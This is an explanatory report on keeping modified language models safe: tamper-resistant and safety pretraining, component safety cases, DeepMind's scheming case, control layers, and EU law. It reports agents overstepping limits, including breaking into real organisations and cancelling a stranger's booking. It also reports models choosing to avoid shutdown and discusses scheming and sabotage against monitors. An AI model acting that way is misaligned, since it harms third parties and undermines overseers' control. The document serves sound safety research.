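Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the weights for a later attack. The developer simulates harmful retraining many times and adjusts the original weights so that the retraining fails. In general terms, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

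$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{harmful}}(A(\theta))\right]$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, and $L_{\text{useful}}$ and $L_{\text{harmful}}$ measure its errors on useful and harmful tasks. Because the harmful-task error is subtracted, training favors weights that leave the model bad at the harmful task even after the attack. The number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for this protection.

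The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulated. A real attacker can use different data or train for longer, and has no reason to stop after one failure. The developer also has to let legitimate customers fine-tune the model, although the software can't easily distinguish their training from an attacker's.

TAR's developers tested this well-known method against as many as 500 steps of harmful retraining, and early results looked encouraging. But two independent studies, which O'Brien and colleagues summarise, found that it struggled to resist retraining. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

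O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, which had done best in one of the independent studies. They left out TAR because it was expensive and hard to run. The independent results are still a good reason to reject a claim of tamper resistance that only the method's inventors have tested. A convincing test would let outsiders choose their own retraining methods and would report the model's useful abilities alongside its resistance.

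### Teach refusal during pretraining

Filtering training data works for knowledge because a model can't easily recite specialised facts it has never seen. It doesn't work the same way for refusal, because a model needs very little knowledge to try to help with a harmful request, and leaving unsafe text out of its training may only deprive it of examples of how to respond.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Safety Pretraining* while developing SafeLM, the teacher in the distillation experiments. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained one version of the model only on text that scored 0. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks on this version succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a version trained on all the text.

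SafeLM's developers therefore rewrote most of the unsafe text. Another language model turned text with scores of 1 to 3 into material such as lessons or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. SafeLM could still learn the history, but in a different context.

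The developers turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into short articles about ethics, so that the lessons wouldn't appear only in chat form. The table shows the effect of adding each kind of material.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
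|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics added as well | 20.0% |

The developers also scattered a special marker through unsafe passages during pretraining, which brought the rate down to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only in later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the model had to learn it early for the protection to last.

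Special software can also use the marker while the model writes, by looking ahead and discarding possible continuations that are likely to lead to it. That software is part of the deployment, so a company that runs SafeLM with ordinary software doesn't get this part of the protection.

### What SafeLM's safety cost

Training on rewritten text, refusals and ethics articles seems to do little harm to general ability when the comparison is fair. Maini and colleagues' model trained on this data averaged 42.9% on nine general tests, against 42.8% for a model they trained in the same way on the original text. Mathematics was an exception, with the score falling from 7.0% to 4.7%.

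The much larger gap in the distillation section came from comparing SafeLM with SmolLM2. The two models were trained separately, so much of that gap may have nothing to do with safety. It is less clear whether excessive refusal increased. Maini and colleagues found no increase when they tested 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but elsewhere in the paper they say excessive refusal made the model modestly less helpful.

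SafeLM's protection also withstands accidental damage better than deliberate retraining. When Shang and colleagues replaced 40% of the mathematics training data with harmful examples, SafeLM's attack success rate on a separate set of requests reached 40.8%. An ordinary model of the same size had reached 38.4% after training on the mathematics data alone.

O'Brien and colleagues saw less benefit when they retrained a filtered model from the SafeLM project entirely on harmful examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. The two studies used different training data and tests, and perhaps different versions of the model. Their results are compatible if early safety training protects against a small amount of harmful data but not a large amount.

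That would still help the refund company, whose emails probably contain little harmful material. It is much less reassuring for a developer worried about criminals.

### Teach broader dispositions early

Honesty and acceptance of human control aren't facts either. Several groups have tried to teach such dispositions through documents about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data that included invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the data.

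They then had the models choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, such as by helping it avoid shutdown. The ordinary model chose the self-serving action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rate only to 31%, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

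The researchers had written an average of about 2,800 documents for each of these test situations, which makes the 9% less impressive. Better evidence is that the rate fell from 40% to 6% in a separate set of situations for which they had written no documents.

Much of the benefit survived ordinary post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well, so developers may not have to repeat all of pretraining. The added documents lowered scores on a set of general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow harmful training.

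Choosing between two written options is also easier than behaving well during a long task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter that shares work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about one of these motives, between pretraining and post-training.

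Next, they fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model trained on this mixture followed the charter 13% of the time.

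Asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change. Both versions could describe the charter, and both claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit. The officer should test what the model does when following its principles would cost money. If a small share of the old customer emails show staff rejecting valid claims to save money, fine-tuning on them could teach the refund agent to do the same, even if it can still recite the refund policy.

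The early documents also worked poorly for rules that later training didn't demonstrate. After fine-tuning on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter.

The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points after one kind of reinforcement learning. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

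Developers' own studies differ on how long the effects of early training in good behaviour last. As Baines and colleagues summarise them, Anthropic researchers found that training on documents about Claude's principles improved behaviour in new agent tasks, and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers found that the effects of similar training tended to disappear when a model learned to reason, with no clear gain in more realistic tests. The studies used different methods, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their own conditions only once. For now, a developer should treat this early training as a helpful start and test the behaviour again after every later stage.

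### Skills that can't be filtered out

Some dangerous abilities depend more on general skill than on a separate body of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which is valuable for legitimate work but can also help an attacker. A developer could leave descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but a model that codes well may still work out many of them. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers.

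Unlearning has the same problem, because people need much the same skill to find a flaw whether they plan to fix it or exploit it. Tamper-resistant training would have to stop a criminal from improving the model's coding while allowing a software company to do so.

OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. A more capable model would have fewer of these weaknesses, no matter what its developer had left out of the training data. So for cyberattacks, none of these methods can replace testing a retrained copy before release. A developer that finds the copy too dangerous may have to keep the weights private.

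## Decide who must show what

The company can't run every test on the officer's long list, though she has so far assumed that it must. It doesn't know exactly what the developer left out of the pretraining data, and nobody on its staff could judge whether a retrained copy would help someone build a weapon. The developer, meanwhile, has never seen the company's mailbox or payment system. Each claim needs someone who can support it, and the choice depends partly on an old disagreement about whether a model can be safe by itself.

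### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining the model alone. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an approaching deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

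Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor its use, because the host can review hundreds of requests from one account, which provide far more information than the single request available to the model.

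Their argument is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents, cheating on tasks and prompt injection, and they exempt material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with several of these points but rejects the general claim. He thinks some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

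Missing knowledge supports O'Keefe's view, because a model that never learned certain biology answers poorly whoever asks and for whatever reason, without having to guess anyone's intentions. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so the claim can rest on the weights alone only as long as nothing around them supplies the missing knowledge. *Position* (2026), which treats limiting what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment, recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each kind fails in its own way when used alone.

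Filtering can't help with phishing, because phishing takes no rare knowledge. The refund agent faces the same difficulty every day. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel can write the same email as an honest one. No amount of safety training will let the model tell the two apart from the text alone, but the courier's delivery record might show which report is false.

Dispositions are harder to assign to either the weights or the deployment. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe three incidents in which agents using Claude models broke into real organisations during security tests. The agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. In one incident, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The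 error was in the deployment, but what the models did next probably depended partly on their weights. The comparison is loose because the incidents were separate.

Another of their cases is closer to refunds. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front. The model's developer could have prevented this by making the model less willing to cancel a stranger's booking, and the gym by having its software check who owned the booking, but neither could make the other's fix.

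O'Keefe seems right about the general question. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the kind of fraud the refund agent will probably see most often.

### What suppliers of other parts provide

Other industries have long bought safety-critical parts from suppliers who can't know where each part will end up. A company that makes a brake sensor may sell it to a dozen carmakers. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the company develop the sensor as a "safety element out of context". The company writes down its assumptions of use, such as the temperature range and how quickly the car must react to a fault signal. Each carmaker then has to show that its car meets those assumptions.

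IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a safety manual for the same purpose. The supplier of a compliant part provides the manual, and the buyer follows it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI developers supply a component safety case, a documented safety argument for a model used as part of other people's systems, with the conditions under which the argument holds. Developers would also describe the model's known failures and provide reliability figures. They would publish capability results for an identified configuration, so that customers could estimate how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand. According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide such cases.

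For the refund company's model, the conditions might read:

> Without a filter or system prompt, these weights refused 320 of 400 harmful requests. This result applies at 16 bits with the supplied chat template, but not after further training. Users must provide their own input filter. We have not tested the weights with tools that can spend money.

The last sentence may be the most useful to the officer, because it tells her that nobody has done the payment tests.

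### What did DeepMind's safety case cover?

Google DeepMind published the nearest thing to a public component case, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

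*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that its six reviewers, including Barrett and Bloomfield, couldn't tell which system DeepMind had assured. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

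Given these gaps, the reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the relevant skills on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment, where tools and accumulated context could add to what the model can do. The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

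It was also unclear how long the case was valid. The argument relied on the models lacking certain capabilities, and DeepMind was presumably still trying to develop some of them. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so internal documents may answer some of their questions. They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, which suggests that a customer would have even more trouble assessing the others.

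### A robot maker that buys the model without the oversight

Barrett and colleagues then tried to use DeepMind's argument as a customer would. They imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people, for instance in a car factory. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robot software and needs to show that the agent won't sabotage it.

DeepMind's argument was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered deployment inside Google and assumed that Google's oversight of its own staff would also work on an AI, so it was partly a claim about the deployment, not just the weights. In the paper's words, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to rule out any death and any loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' figure. The argument also faced unresolved objections,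 some of which DeepMind had raised itself.

RobotCorp therefore had to build its own case. It set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of unacceptable harm over three months, and divided this among three causes:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}}_{\text{human malice}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{scheming}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{mistakes}} = \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}$$

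Trial use alone could not confirm such small numbers. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1 in 40,000 takes about 120,000 trials without a failure. Each trial lasts three months, so one company would need 30,000 years. RobotCorp planned to rely mainly on layers of control instead. Physical limits on the robot would hold whatever the software did. Automatic tools that the agent couldn't alter would check every code change, and reviewers would make their first pass without seeing the agent's explanation. The company would test these checks by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks caught.

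RobotCorp tied its claim to one model version, one harness and one set of permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could propose code but not add it to the product until the new configuration passed its tests. The refund company could copy this rule by having the agent propose refunds for a person to approve after any such change, until the new configuration passes its tests.

The exercise shows how much work falls to a customer, but it doesn't show that the controls would succeed. A team of four with two senior advisers worked on it for twelve weeks and gathered no evidence about the new controls. They also admit that nobody derived the limit of 1 in 10,000. By the end, the fictional managers were deciding only whether to pay for more safety work, and no longer whether to deploy the agent.

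### Could separate cases hide the whole?

Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety arguments for AI into pieces, such as a separate case for pretraining. They argue that the stages of development affect one another and that a good safety case should evaluate the whole system. In the gym incident, for example, the model's developer and the gym could each have written a reasonable account of their own part without noticing how the two parts would interact.

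But they also note that established safety cases can include analyses of both components and whole systems. So their objection is strongest when a component's safety case replaces the customer's own. RobotCorp would have used DeepMind's argument as one part of a larger case, just as a carmaker uses a sensor supplier's.

What counts as a component also depends on who is assessing it. Lu and Bengio point out that a model with its harness and guardrails can itself become a component of a larger system. If the refund company sold its agent to online shops, it would be their supplier and would owe them a statement of conditions like the one it wanted from the developer.

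### The refund agent, claim by claim

The refund agent now runs on fine-tuned, quantized weights with access to a mailbox and a payment system. The table assigns each safety claim about this setup to the people who can support it.

| Claim | Support | What voids it | Who retests | If the retest fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks detailed knowledge of biological weapons | Filtered pretraining data and tests of a copy retrained for harm | Training on related biology, or a tool that can search for it | The developer for the released weights; the company if its own data or tools touch the subject | The company removes the data or the tool |
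| The model refuses openly fraudulent requests | Paired refusal tests | Fine-tuning, quantization, or a new template or system prompt | The company, on the exact file it runs | The company repairs the copy or returns to an earlier one |
| The agent is honest and treats customers equally | Tests inside the harness, including some unrelated to refunds | Fine-tuning, distillation or a new harness | The company | The agent drafts replies and a person sends them |
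| The agent ignores instructions hidden in emails | Attacks on a copy with a fake mailbox | A new model, harness or tool | The company, starting from any tests its harness supplier provides | The company restores the last version that passed |
| No refund above $200 goes out without a person's approval | A rule in the payment software | A change to that software or to the agent's permissions | The payments team | The company stops automatic payments |
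| Fraud attempts lead to at most ten wrong payments a year | The calculation below | Any change above, or more fraud than expected | The risk officer | A person approves every refund |

The last claim combines the model with a safeguard around it. Suppose the company expects 1,000 fraud attempts a year that would lead to a wrong payment if the agent complied. Before any payment leaves, ordinary software compares it with the order and the courier's record. The expected number of wrong payments is

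$$N_{\text{wrong}} = N_{\text{attempts}} \times P(\text{agent requests payment}) \times P(\text{check misses it, given the request})$$

In 400 simulated fraud attempts, the agent requests a wrong payment 8 times, or 2%. The company then sends 200 wrong payment requests from its test runs through the software check, which misses 20, or 10%. The best estimate is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 wrong payments a year. A more cautious estimate, using the upper ends of both 95% intervals (3.9% and 15%), is about 6, which is still below ten.

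A month later, the harness supplier releases an update. On the same 400 attempts, the agent now requests 30 wrong payments, or 7.5%. The best estimate rises to 7.5 a year, which is still within the limit, but the upper figure rises to about 16. The company can no longer support its claim, so a person approves every refund until the company restores the old harness or improves the check.

The claim can also fail without any change to the agent. If fraud attempts double to 2,000 a year, the upper figure rises to about 12 even for the original version. Somebody has to keep counting attempts after the tests are over.

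### How the law divides the duties

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who is responsible for a modified model. Its AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system that contains one. When a company integrates somebody else's model into a system, the model's developer normally remains responsible for the model, and the company may become the provider of the system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

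| Party | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, with exemptions for many open-source models. If the model poses systemic risk, also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce that risk |
| Modifier whose change is not significant | No duties as a model provider |
| Modifier whose change is significant | The duties of a model provider, limited to the modification |
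| Provider of a system that talks to people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Provider or deployer of a high-risk system | Further duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields. The threshold applies only to outsiders. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

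Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that they avoid these duties by keeping a model in-house. Under the guidelines, a developer also places a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on August 24.

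The rules for high-risk systems start later because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, so a system advertised for almost anything, without excluding high-risk uses, may count as high-risk. Some duties can also pass to a deployer, for example when it gives an existing system a high-risk purpose.

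American state laws concentrate on the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California's strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails falls far below these limits, so these laws don't require it to repeat any safety test.

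### Where the legal threshold misses the evidence

A rough calculation puts the refund company far below the European threshold. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. If the original model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the company's emails contain 200 million tokens and it trains on them three times. That takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.004% of the original training. The company could do more than 8,000 times as much training before reaching the threshold.

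Yet fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's refusal, and rounding the weights or changing the harness can weaken it without any training. The threshold might also make a company a provider for spending half the original computation on teaching a model Finnish and Estonian, even if the model's refusals hadn't changed.

The threshold is reasonable for the Commission's purpose of identifying new models, because the amount of computation is a reasonable sign of whether somebody has made a more capable one. The broader test of significant change could also cover a small modification that greatly raised systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes that test as a case-by-case judgement, and reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the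 one-third mark. However, a change falling below the threshold is not evidence that the model is as safe as before.

The guidelines fit the evidence much better where they say that a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk rules by pointing to its model's safeguards. The European Commission (2025) considers that the model still poses systemic risk and that the safeguards are part of how the developer manages it. This is especially sensible for open weights, because the safeguards may not stay in place after release.

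Neither the threshold nor the American laws cover the refund company's ordinary changes. If the officer wants somebody to retest the model after fine-tuning or quantization, she'll have to require that in a contract or in the company's own rules.

### How much retesting is too much?

A serious objection to asking everyone to test everything is the amount of labor it would take. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one argument about one model. Reviewing each of the roughly 150,000 models derived from Qwen at that scale would take about 50,000 person-years, mostly on models that hardly anyone uses.

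Suppose the refund agent needs a full retest after each retraining, which takes five working days, and a short test after each harness update, which takes half a day. If the company retrains the model every month and updates the harness in each of the other 40 weeks, testing takes 80 days a year. Retraining twice a year instead could save about 50 of those days. The officer should spend most of the testing time on leaked card details and unfair treatment of some customers, because either could cost the company much more than ten wrong payments of at most $200, which would total at most $2,000.

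Many companies couldn't run these tests well even if they had the time. A small company may have nobody who can write adaptive attacks or check a judge model's errors. Barrett and colleagues had experienced safety engineers and still found it hard to design adequate controls. They call it a major structural problem that so many companies must each design their own. A bad test can be worse than none if the company concludes from it that a vulnerable agent is safe.

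This is a good reason to move shared tests to whoever can run them once for everybody. If 5,000 companies use the same 4-bit file, the person who made it can test its refusals and publish the results. Each company then needs only to check that it has the same file and settings. Harness suppliers can do the same for hidden instructions. Such results are useful only if others can compare them, and Lu and Bengio want common formats for safety evidence that also protect confidential information. The company would still need to test its own payment rules and the effect of its own emails.

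Sharing the work may also weaken responsibility for it. The developer may expect the company to test the agent, while the company assumes the developer already has, so the table names someone for each retest. The EU's code of practice already requires something similar within a single developer. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provide the people, money and computing power for each. The code doesn't divide duties between the developer and its customers, but a small company could use the same four categories. One person might cover several of them, though a manager who wants the agent deployed quickly shouldn't be the only one to approve its tests.

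Narayanan and Kapoor concede that accepting their argument makes legal responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". They mention the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the gym case, that was probably whoever ran the booking software, since checking who owns a reservation is a routine precaution. For dangerous knowledge in the weights, it is almost certainly the developer, because repeating pretraining would be expensive for any customer.

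Component safety cases could make this problem worse if developers use them mainly to avoid blame. A developer might require that a person review every output, even though it knows that customers buy agents to avoid this review. The condition would protect the developer from blame without improving safety. Before relying on such a safety case, the officer should check whether the company can meet each condition and, if it can't, ask the developer what happens when that condition isn't met.
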